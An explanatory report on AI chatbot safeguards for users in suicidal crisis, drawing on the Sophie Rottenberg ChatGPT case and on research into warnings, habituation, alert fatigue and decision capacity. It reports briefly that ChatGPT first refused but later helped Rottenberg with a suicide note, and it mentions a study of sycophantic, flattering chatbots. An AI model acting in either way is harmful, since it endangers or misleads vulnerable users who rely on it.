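# AI safeguards for users in crisis who cannot act on warnings

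## What disclaimers and warnings ask of the user

General-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not medical products, but many people use them for emotional support, and some do so while thinking about suicide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published figures in autumn 2025 suggesting that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at about 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million users the company cites.

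AI companies protect these users largely through disclaimers, warnings and crisis referrals. A disclaimer states what a product is not or cannot do, such as "not a doctor" or "can make mistakes". A warning names a hazard and says how to avoid it. A crisis referral points the user to a hotline, an emergency service or other human help. Such messages are common. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of how 41 language models answer questions about mental health treatment, 85% of 35,055 responses recommended consulting a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of responses recommended a professional.

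### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, her best friend found a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, and Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared it with NPR. Much of the log was about ordinary things like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also used a popular ready-made prompt to set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her human therapist and her best friend.

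In *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), Reiley wrote that her daughter also told her parents she was suicidal, in December 2024, but then reassured them that the crisis was passing and that she was committed to living. Her parents and doctors believed her. She had told ChatGPT more, including a plan that she stated in early November.

Most of ChatGPT's advice was standard. When she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, it replied with a list of steps: talking to a therapist, consulting a psychiatrist about medication, making a safety plan (a personal list of triggers, coping strategies and people to contact) and dialing 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In reply to the November message, it urged her to reach out to someone right away.

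Only part of her response to this advice is known. She was already seeing a therapist, but she told ChatGPT that she was not being truthful in those sessions and did not plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts. NPR could not establish whether she contacted 988. In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, the broadcast version of the same reporting, Chatterjee (2026) said it was unclear whether she followed any of the chatbot's advice. Scripps News reported that her setup prompt told ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals or outside resources, but the log that NPR quotes contains both kinds of referral. If the prompt did include that instruction, ChatGPT did not consistently follow it.

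In NPR's paraphrase, Reiley thinks her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice. Reiley herself called it "ignorable", probably because it was a lot of bullet points. A better-written message might have helped if the format was the problem, but rewording would have done little if her daughter could not act. The log is not enough to determine which explanation is right, or what part the chatbot played in her daughter's death. Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death, though she thinks her daughter might have confided more in other people without ChatGPT.

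### Informational and behavioural safeguards

The 988 referral in that log was an informational safeguard, which works only if the user takes in a message and acts on it. A behavioural safeguard changes what the product does, what the user can do or who becomes involved, so it relies less on the user responding to a message.

ChatGPT gives people at risk the number of a local crisis line. Since May 2026 it has also offered Trusted Contact, which lets a user name a person in advance, who must agree to the role. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the exchange. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message with a general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no transcript. The user doesn't have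 to do anything during the crisis for the message to be sent.

Users do have to do something beforehand, though. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the feature is a small step in the right direction but still puts the responsibility back on the user. So informational and behavioural safeguards differ in degree, and they should be compared by how much they require of the user, and when.

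Behavioural safeguards can also be unreliable. A refusal is a behavioural safeguard, and ChatGPT at first refused to help Rottenberg with a suicide note but later helped with one.

### One line of text, stage by stage

People who study product warnings use a standard model, communication-human information processing (C-HIP), to work out where a message fails. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) describe a source sending a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver then has to get through several stages: attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and behaviour. Any stage can be a bottleneck that stops the process, according to Conzola and Wogalter's (2001) *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*.

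The model comes from research on warnings such as product labels and workplace signs, so applying it to a crisis referral is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one, since a referral such as "If you are in crisis, call this number" also tells a person in danger what to do about it.

The user has to take the source of a warning seriously. Wogalter and colleagues report that who people think a warning comes from affects how hazardous they judge the situation to be and how much they believe the message. With a chatbot, the source is hard to identify. A company set the policy and a model wrote the sentence, but on Rottenberg's screen the warning came from Harry.

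A warning also has to reach users through the channel they are using. One that appears only in text is no use to someone who is talking to the product aloud. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, the journalist Stephanie Hepburn describes testing ChatGPT on GPT-4o, a model that is now old. The text version consistently offered crisis resources, but the voice version offered none until Hepburn asked, and then gave the lifeline's old, longer number.

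Attention comes in two parts in the later version of the model that Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, describe: switching to the message, and staying with it. The user has to turn from whatever they hoped the chatbot would answer and keep reading until they have the number. Bold type, colour and borders help. So does placing a warning close to the hazard in time and space, and here a chatbot has a real advantage over a label on a bottle, because the line can arrive seconds after someone writes that they want to die. Clutter hurts. In the reply that NPR quotes, 988 came at the end of the third item under the second heading. (Reiley's guess about bullet points has some evidence against it, incidentally. Wogalter and colleagues cite research in which outlines held attention longer than paragraphs and produced more compliance. But they also caution that few people will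 read a lengthy message.)

Even a sentence this short can be hard to understand, because "If you are in crisis" is a condition and the user has to decide whether they meet it. Someone who has had the same thoughts every day for three months may not think of today as a crisis. Wogalter and colleagues list four components of an effective warning: a signal word such as "DANGER", the hazard, the consequences and a directive for avoiding them. Designers can leave out a component that the others make obvious. The crisis message has a clear directive, a vague hazard and no consequences, and it doesn't explain who will answer or what they will do. Mayhorn and Wogalter also treat memory as part of comprehension, which matters because the worst hour may come when the chat window is closed. A three-digit phone number is easier to recall than a ten-digit one. A familiar warning can also bring a hazard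 to mind even when a person barely looks at it, so a message that someone skims one month could still help them the next.

Next, the user has to believe that the danger is real, that it applies to them, and that calling would help. The last of these may be the hardest. Reiley told Hepburn that many people confide in chatbots because their families won't find out and nobody will hospitalize them against their will. To someone with those fears, a hotline number may look like what they came to the chatbot to avoid. Disclaimers can also backfire at this stage. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take a statement like "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty rather than a reason for caution.

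A person can believe all of this and still not want to call. Green, in *Safety Hierarchy*, calls the burden of following a warning the "cost of compliance". Green argues that people use a product to get something done, and safety gets in the way. To follow this line, the user has to break off a conversation that is free, patient and already under way and start another with a stranger.

The last stage is behaviour. The user has to dial, wait, speak and tell the truth. C-HIP doesn't treat telling the truth as a separate step, since the model ends once the person complies. But a person can follow a referral without revealing that they are suicidal. Rottenberg was already seeing a therapist, which was the first suggestion on ChatGPT's list, and the therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

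Losses along this path compound. If each of the five receiver stages, from attention to behaviour, loses 10% of the people who reach it, about 59% (0.9⁵) end up calling. If each stage loses 20%, about 33% do. These loss rates are invented and real stages are less regular, but the calculation shows how a message with no obvious flaw can still fail to get many people to call.

*How to design browser security and privacy alerts* (2018) calls C-HIP somewhat unrealistic because the model leaves out noise, meaning anything that interferes with a message on its way to the receiver. It considers Cranor's human-in-the-loop framework more comprehensive. That framework, set out in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, applies C-HIP to computer security and adds impediments to communication and the user's personal characteristics. Mayhorn and Wogalter's version of C-HIP also accounts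 for the surroundings and the receiver's condition.

For a person in crisis, these additions may matter more than the stages. All five receiver stages happen in the same person, so whatever weakens one can weaken the rest. An average success rate would then hide that the failures are concentrated among the people the line is meant to help.

### Why engineers warn last

Safety engineers have long considered warnings their weakest tool. They usually rank their options by the safety hierarchy, or hierarchy of hazard control: remove the hazard by design, guard against it if that isn't possible, and warn about it if neither is.

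*The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) gives the example of a turkey fryer, a large pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand that tips over easily. The owner's manual includes a warning to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would make the fryer harder to tip, whoever was near it. The warning alone leaves the fryer just as unstable and relies on someone to watch the children and pets.

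The paper's other example is the reclining car seat. A passenger who reclines too far loses the protection of the shoulder belt. Virtually all manufacturers deal with this by putting a warning in the owner's manual, but studies find that most people are unaware of the danger. An interlock could guard against it by stopping the car from setting off with a seat too far back and stopping the seat from reclining while the engine runs. A tired driver could still pull over, turn off the engine and lie back.

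Laughery and Wogalter rank warnings third because people may not see or hear them, may not understand them, or may understand them and still not comply, which are the same bottlenecks as in C-HIP. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has a longer ranking for workplaces: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. According to NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the top three are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Warnings belong near the bottom, and the University of Texas's *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet* lists them as administrative controls. Green compares several published versions of the hierarchy and finds that they differ in detail but all rank methods that depend on user behaviour below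 design. Green adds that warnings are cheap, shift responsibility from the designer to the user, and work worst when the user sees no risk.

Green calls a ranking like this a useful rule of thumb, not a scientific principle. Laughery and Wogalter point out that a redesign can cost too much, spoil the product or introduce a new hazard, as when a hairspray maker swaps a flammable propellant for one toxic to the eyes. They also insist that a safer design is no reason to drop the warning.

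All of that applies to chatbots, but with chatbots part of the hazard also lies outside the product, because no redesign of ChatGPT can remove a user's suicidal thoughts. The company can design how ChatGPT responds to those thoughts, but a safeguard there could plausibly create a new hazard, like the toxic propellant. If a chatbot shut down at the first mention of suicide, a user who had told nobody else might be left without anyone to talk to.

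The crisis line number should probably stay on the screen, but it is doubtful whether a company should rely on it. Doing so leaves the user responsible for every step from noticing the number to acting on it. An acute crisis is a short period in which a person is at high risk of serious harm and may have impaired judgement. This may include reduced decision capacity, which is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice at a particular time. A user in this state may be unable to complete those steps.

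## How far warnings change behaviour, and how repetition weakens them

Even people who are calm and able to act often ignore warnings. Researchers have measured this with food and drink labels, security messages on computers and phones, and alerts that hospital software shows doctors. None of this research is about people in a suicidal crisis, but it gives a rough idea of what an informational safeguard can achieve in good conditions. Such a safeguard is unlikely to work better in a crisis.

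### From noticing a label to acting on it

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 effect sizes from 66 earlier articles, more than three times as many effect sizes as the most comprehensive meta-analysis before it. It separates labels that urge people to cut down or stop, like a health warning on a wine bottle, from labels on safe use, like an instruction to wear gloves with a drain cleaner. The table gives the average correlation between a label and each outcome.

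| Outcome | Labels to cut down or stop | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

A correlation of 0 would mean that the label made no difference, and 1 would mean that the outcome depended on the label alone. If half of a group sees a label and half of the whole group acts safely, a correlation of .18 means that 59% of the people who saw the label acted safely, against 41% of those who didn't. A correlation of .39 means about 70% against 30%.

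That is a respectable difference, but you can't tell from a correlation how many people act overall. If only 5% of the whole group acted safely, the same .18 would mean that about 9% of the people who saw the label did so, against 1% of those who didn't see it. The label would have made safe behaviour about eight times as likely, but 91% of the people who saw it would still not have followed it.

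For labels about cutting down or stopping, the figures mostly shrink from attention to behaviour, roughly as expected from the C-HIP model. Because they are averages over many studies, dividing one by another won't give the share of people who drop out between two stages.

Surprisingly, the safe-use labels correlate almost twice as strongly with behaviour (.39) as with judgement (.21). Apparently, people often change what they do without first changing their minds. For example, someone who reads "wear gloves" can put on gloves without forming any opinion about the chemical.

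The most likely explanation for the gap between .18 and .39 is what Green calls the cost of compliance. Someone using drain cleaner can put on gloves in a few seconds and still clear the drain, but someone who wants to drink wine has to give up some of it to follow the warning. This explanation fits the correlations well, though they can't prove it on their own.

A crisis referral does not clearly fit either kind of label. Like a label on safe use, it contains one short instruction, and dialling 988 takes seconds. But calling also means giving up the conversation that the user came for, which makes a referral closer to a message telling someone to stop, so .18 is probably the better guide.

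The meta-analysis also found that labels were more effective when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for them, with a correlation of .49, higher than anything in the table. If this carries over to crisis referrals, what a user already knows about a crisis line may matter more than how the chatbot words the referral.

Exposure frequency had a small positive correlation of .12, so seeing a label more often seems to help slightly. This seems to conflict with the evidence on repetition below, but both can be true, because people may pay less attention to a label each time they see it and still learn something from repeated exposure.

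### Where warnings do work

In *Sugary drink warnings*, Grummon and Hall (2020) pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people. Some participants saw drinks with a warning, such as "Beverages with added sugar contribute to obesity", and others saw them with no label or a neutral one. Each effect size (*d*) is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

Warnings on sugary drinks had a large effect on whether people noticed a label (0.83 standard deviations) and on how much they thought about the drinks' health effects (0.65). They cut hypothetical purchases by 0.32 standard deviations and actual purchases by 0.17. This means that about 57% of people who saw no warning bought more than the average person who saw one. The figure for actual purchases comes from four experiments with 1,407 people, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.30, and is equivalent to a correlation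 of only about .08.

A small effect like this can be valuable. Grummon and Hall cite simulations in which people consume 15 to 30 fewer calories a day from sugary drinks and obesity falls by 1.5% to 7.8%. That reasoning suits a health ministry, which cares about the total effect, better than it suits a safeguard against suicide. A message that gets a few more people in a thousand to call is a real gain, but it does not protect a user who ignores it and may be in immediate danger.

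In the experiments, warnings that named a disease or another health harm reduced hypothetical purchases by 0.35, compared with 0.18 for warnings that only described the contents, such as "High in sugar". Only two studies in this comparison tested the contents warnings, so the result is tentative. Still, it counts against crisis messages that give a phone number without saying why calling might help.

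In *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020) pooled nine trials of health warnings on food and alcohol, with 12,635 people. They found a larger effect, with participants 26% less likely to choose a product that carried a warning. If 50 people in 100 would choose a drink with no warning, about 37 would choose it with one. Labels with a picture seemed to work better than text alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the choices were hypothetical, and hypothetical choices can shift more than actual ones, as the sugary drink results show.

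UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The meta-analysis also found positive results, and no sign that the warnings drove people to cigarettes instead. But people who want to quit do not always do so. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI. Detailed labels changed how people saw a chatbot that flattered them, but not how susceptible they were to its advice.

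### Why a repeated message loses attention

All the experiments that Grummon and Hall reviewed showed people warnings in a single session, and those that Clarke and colleagues reviewed measured the outcome immediately after a single exposure. None of them tested the effect of seeing the same label dozens of times. A regular chatbot user may see the same disclaimer far more often than that, and *The Transparency Trap* points out that AI disclaimers often appear regardless of topic or risk.

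Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) gives the example of a bedside clock whose owner no longer hears it ticking. Habituation is useful because most of what reaches the senses doesn't matter, but it can also weaken a person's response to a repeated safety message.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains why repetition weakens warnings using dual-process theory, which the psychologists Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970. When people first see a warning, the brain builds a model of it. The next time, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares what is on the screen with that model. If the two match, the brain responds less and relies on the stored model. If they don't, the response comes back, a process that Vance and colleagues call sensitization. The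 model also fades with time, so a break from the warning should restore some of the response.

This account combines two theories. Dissegna and colleagues attribute the comparison with a stored model to Sokolov. They describe dual-process theory as involving two systems in the nervous system, one that responds less with each repetition and one that controls arousal and can temporarily strengthen the response. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* notes that researchers largely agree on what habituation looks like but not on how to explain it.

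Dissegna and colleagues describe a newer theory, from Hall and Rodriguez, in which the response to a stimulus weakens because nothing ever follows it. If that is right, changing a warning's colours would not address the cause, and the warning would remain effective only if something happened after it appeared.

The setting can matter too. Someone who has stopped hearing a clock may notice it again after moving it to another room. In one experiment that Dissegna and colleagues review, people learned to ignore a distracting flash on a screen that showed a countryside scene in the background. The next day, the flash distracted them again if the background had changed to an industrial landscape, but not if it had stayed the same. Moving a crisis message to a different part of the screen might therefore regain some attention. However, the evidence in humans is thin, and studies that measured skin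 conductance found no such effect.

Habituation can start almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and continued to fall after that.

Repetition can also hide a change in the message. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Users may therefore miss an urgent message if a company puts it in the box where the routine disclaimer usually appears.

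### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

Vance and colleagues tested in two experiments whether habituation lasts from one day to the next and whether it affects what people do. Both experiments compared ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" warnings, which change appearance each time they are shown.

The first experiment measured attention. Sixteen people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days, and the results cover 15 of them because the scanner malfunctioned once. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 different security warnings shown four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Participants rated how severe each warning was, which kept them engaged, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

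On the first day, people's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen about 19%, to 7.35. Within a single day, each repeat of an unchanging warning reduced the number of stops by about 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for a varied warning. Brain activity followed the same pattern, and a comparison with images participants hadn't seen before showed that tiredness alone didn't explain the decline. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and it recovered no better for varied warnings.

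These results show that people looked at the warnings less, but not that they were less safe, because someone who recognises a warning may need only a glance to do the right thing. The conditions were also unusual, since participants read 160 warnings a day in a scanner.

The second experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers built an app store and asked students to use it on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. They told the students that the study was about how people rank apps and that the store was unconnected to the research team. Each day the students chose three of ten apps in a new category, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions that the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the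 microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of these four permissions, and the students had to pass a quiz on which four they were.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be counted. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 each per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a dangerous permission. Adherence here means the share of those 2,695 warnings after which the student rejected the app. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of the 102 to see unchanging warnings and 47 to see varied ones. They made 16 designs for the varied group, half of them animated, and introduced a new set of four every four days.

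Two groups of students both started at 87% adherence to warnings. After three weeks, adherence had fallen to 55% among those who saw the same design every time and to 76% among those who saw varied designs.

The statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to these results shows how the loss builds up. It works with odds, meaning the chance that a student rejects a risky app divided by the chance that they install it. For unchanging warnings, the natural logarithm of the odds is approximately:

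log-odds of adherence = 2.08 − 0.027 × (number of warnings seen so far)

Adherence starts at 89%, which is odds of about 8 to 1, or log-odds of 2.08. Fifteen weekdays at 4.74 warnings a day make 71 warnings. Each warning lowers the log-odds by 0.027, so all 71 lower them by 1.92, to about 0.16, and adherence falls to about 54%. A single warning lowers the odds by less than 3%, too little for anyone to notice from one to the next, but the odds halve with every 26 warnings.

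When warnings are varied, the log-odds of adherence fall by only 0.012 with each warning. Adherence that started at the same 89% would fall to about 77% after 71 warnings.

This formula omits the recovery in adherence after a break. In the full model, a gap of a day or more since the last warning adds 0.787 to the log-odds of adherence. At the 71st warning, adherence would then be about 72%, compared with 54% when the warning comes soon after others. Showing a message less often is an easy way to keep it effective.

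Habituation may not fully explain the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they could have learned that the warnings didn't mean much. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet adherence fell much less in the group that saw varied warnings. That is a good argument that habituation explains the 21-point difference between the groups, but it leaves open why adherence still fell by 11 points in the varied group. Most of the warnings were also about harmless permissions, so tapping through them was usually right, and the students got a lot of practice at it.

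The varied designs were also more eye-catching, with animation in half of them, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason they worked better, because the groups started at the same level and diverged only with repetition. Another weakness is that about a quarter of the students dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious.

Three weeks is also too short to tell whether varying the warnings stops working over time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk messages inside chatbots, calls for longer trials for the same reason.

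### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Doctors usually override prescribing software's warnings that two drugs may interact, even though they have the training to understand the alerts and ignoring one could harm a patient. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated the rate at 90%.

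Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the doctor may know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. People often blame these rates on alert fatigue, the idea that clinicians stop engaging with alerts when they get too many, or too many irrelevant ones, but it may not explain every override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews studies in which expert raters judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides to be appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that rates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. An override rate of 80% therefore shows that doctors don't do what most alerts recommend, but it shows very little about how much harm results.

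In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition of alert fatigue and found only one that was usable, a count of alerts. They propose to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Judging which responses are appropriate would also be a problem with a chatbot, because a user who doesn't call a crisis line may have stopped reading the message or may not need it, for example if they are writing a novel.

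In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

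Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders month by month and did not find the gradual decline in clinicians' responses that habituation would produce. They cite another study, however, in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They attribute the earlier results to overload rather than habituation. A repeated reminder about the same patient rarely contains anything new, and clinicians have to spend effort separating it from reminders that matter.

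An alert can also be useless because it appears when the person is already trying to do something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant explained why staff dismiss alerts that pop up when they open a patient's record: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal".

Habituation and overload call for different remedies. A new design may help if people have stopped noticing a message, but if they have learned that the message is usually irrelevant, they will learn to ignore the new design too. In that case, the remedy is to show fewer messages and target them better. This gives AI companies a reason not to attach a disclaimer to every answer, since users who see one on a recipe or a cover letter learn that they can ignore such messages.

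### What a new look cannot repair

Changing a warning's appearance helps when people have stopped looking at it. In the app store experiment, Vance and colleagues had removed most of the other obstacles to heeding the warnings. The quiz ensured that the students knew which permissions were dangerous, and the instructions told them what to do. Rejecting an app was easy, there were others to choose from, and students who approved too many risky apps might lose their course credit. Even so, students who saw varied warnings were installing about a quarter of the risky apps by the end.

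A crisis referral has none of this help. Nobody has rehearsed the right response with the user, and making a call is much harder than cancelling an installation. A red background or an animation could make someone look again at a phone number they have already decided not to call. Such changes can improve only attention, and the later C-HIP stages stay as difficult as before.

The study's figures, such as the 2.7% fall in odds with each showing, shouldn't be applied to crisis referrals. The students were 22 years old on average and were judging app permissions, and the experiment did not set out to study anyone in crisis. A person whose life is at risk has far more reason to heed a message than someone choosing between travel apps, but may be much less able to. It probably still holds that an identical message gets less attention each time, and that a break or a change restores some of it.

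If people habituate to crisis referrals as they do to security warnings, the effect would be strongest in the group the referrals are meant for. A chatbot typically shows a referral when a user mentions suicide, so the people who mention it most often see the same message most often. This is an inference from the security research, but a company could easily check it, because its logs show how many times each user has seen the referral.

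Varying the message makes it harder to remember. A reasonable compromise would be to vary the design and the surrounding words but keep the service's name and number the same.

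## What an acute crisis does to the ability to act on a warning

Every student in the app store experiment was able to follow the warnings, but some stopped making the effort. Someone in a suicidal crisis may have a strong reason to follow a warning but be less able to do so. Psychiatrists have a way to describe this reduced ability, because they often have to judge whether a patient can consent to treatment.

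### Four abilities behind one decision

In the standard account, Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum divide decision capacity into four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) suggests questions doctors can ask about each. The table summarises them and adds what each ability would mean for someone reading a crisis referral. The last column is an extrapolation, since Grisso and Appelbaum had medical treatment in mind.

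| Ability | What the doctor asks about | What a crisis referral requires |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The illness, the treatment and its risks, in the patient's own words | Knowing what the number is for and who answers |
| Appreciation | Whether the patient believes they are ill and that treatment could help them | Believing "I am in danger, and calling could help me" |
| Reasoning | How the patient compared the options | Weighing a call against not calling |
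| Expressing a choice | What the patient has decided | Deciding to call and sticking to it |

A person has or lacks the capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of a patient whose medicine causes drowsiness, who may be unable to decide just after a dose but perfectly able to decide before the next one. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* points out that the abilities needed for capacity come in degrees, although the final judgement is yes or no. Neither a diagnosis nor an unusual choice proves that someone lacks capacity.

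If a user sees a crisis line number and doesn't call, that doesn't show they are incapable of deciding. They may have called before and found it useless, or they may fear that calling will get them hospitalized against their will. They could be wrong about that and still be reasoning normally.

Appreciation can fail even when understanding is intact. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrene who could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die unless they amputated her feet. But she talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She knew what the surgeons thought but didn't believe it was true of her. This kind of failure is common in legal disputes about capacity. In *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, a study of court judgments, the largest category of reasons concerned the ability to apply information to oneself.

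A suicidal user could be in a similar position. They might be able to explain that 988 is a crisis line for people thinking about suicide and still be certain that it helps only people whose problems have solutions. A clearer message would not help this user, because they already understand it.

The four abilities overlap with the C-HIP stages but leave out the first and the last. A doctor goes through the information with the patient before testing anything, so attention is less of a problem, and the test ends once the patient has stated a decision. A chatbot's message has to get the user's attention without that help. The user also has to act on a decision to call before it can protect them, and someone could pass all four of Appelbaum's tests without doing so.

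Some critics also find the model "too cognitive" because it ignores emotions and values. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) proposes adding a fifth ability, the ability to value. This seems relevant to despair, since a person could understand the argument for calling and still not care how things turn out.

### How many patients lack capacity

Most psychiatric patients can make decisions about their treatment. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of patients had that capacity. Appelbaum reports that 20% to 25% of people admitted to hospital with depression are impaired in at least one of the four abilities, compared with about half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia. Milder depression, treated outside hospital, may not impair capacity at all.

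People who have attempted suicide may do worse. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, interviewed 60 people with depression in French hospitals, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some point. A psychiatrist scored each patient on the four abilities. In the whole group, 30% fell below the cut-off for appreciation, 53% for reasoning and 60% for understanding.

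The patients who had attempted suicide were also more depressed, so Olié and colleagues adjusted for the severity of depression. A past attempt was still associated with lower scores for appreciation (by 0.68 points out of 4), reasoning (1.1 out of 8) and expressing a choice (0.52 out of 2). The difference in understanding was no longer statistically significant.

This is roughly the pattern to expect if suicidal people take in information but have trouble applying it to themselves. The fit is imperfect because understanding was the ability most often found to fall short in the group as a whole. But the interview covers an illness, several treatments and the risks of each, which is far more to take in than a phone number. Olié and colleagues also compared patients by whether they had ever attempted suicide, so their results don't show how anyone would have scored during a crisis.

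### Card games and a moving dot

Other researchers have tested how people decide when money or points are at stake. The usual test is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Some decks pay large wins but lose money over time, and the player has to learn to avoid them. *Decision-making competence in patients with depression and a history of suicide attempt* (Pavlou, Efstathiou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used this task. In most of the studies, people with a history of depression and self-harm did significantly worse than healthy people.

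Comparing people who have attempted suicide only with healthy people leaves open whether the difference is related to suicide or to depression. Zerekidze, Bahlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Risk, reward, and suicide*, therefore tested 49 depressed people who had attempted suicide, 34 depressed people who never had, and 49 healthy people. On the gambling task, healthy people made about 58 good choices out of 100. Both depressed groups made about 50, the number expected from picking decks at random. So the poor performance probably reflects depression, or something that goes with it.

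The people who had attempted suicide did make more errors on a test of self-control, in which they had to press a key for one letter and hold back for another. They wrongly pressed the key 22 times on average, compared with 17 in each of the other groups. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference from healthy people was statistically significant.

Zerekidze and colleagues also measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. They offered each person 256 gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, and used the answers to calculate:

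loss aversion (λ) = weight given to losses ÷ weight given to gains

A person with a λ of 2 would need a possible win of €20 to accept a possible loss of €10. Healthy people averaged 1.4 and both depressed groups averaged 1.1. The difference between healthy people and those who had attempted suicide was also not statistically significant after the correction.

The 20 people who had planned their attempt for three hours or less gave less weight to losses than both comparison groups did. They also preferred immediate rewards over later ones more strongly than people who had planned for longer, but not more strongly than depressed people who had never attempted suicide. If these differences carry over to a crisis, they would weaken warnings, because warnings describe what people could lose, and calling a crisis line takes effort now for relief that comes later. But it's far from certain that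 they do, since the evidence comes from 20 people making choices about small sums of money.

Tsypes, Hallquist and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Exploitation and Suicidal Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder and Depression*, tried to get closer to the conditions of a crisis, when options come and go and time is short. They give the example of someone in distress who could call a friend, but only until the friend's shift starts. In their task, a dot travelled around a circle in four or five seconds, and players pressed a button to stop it. Their points depended on when they pressed, and the best time changed every 40 rounds. Players were exploring if they pressed at very different times from round to round, and exploiting if they kept to the time that had earned the most points so far.

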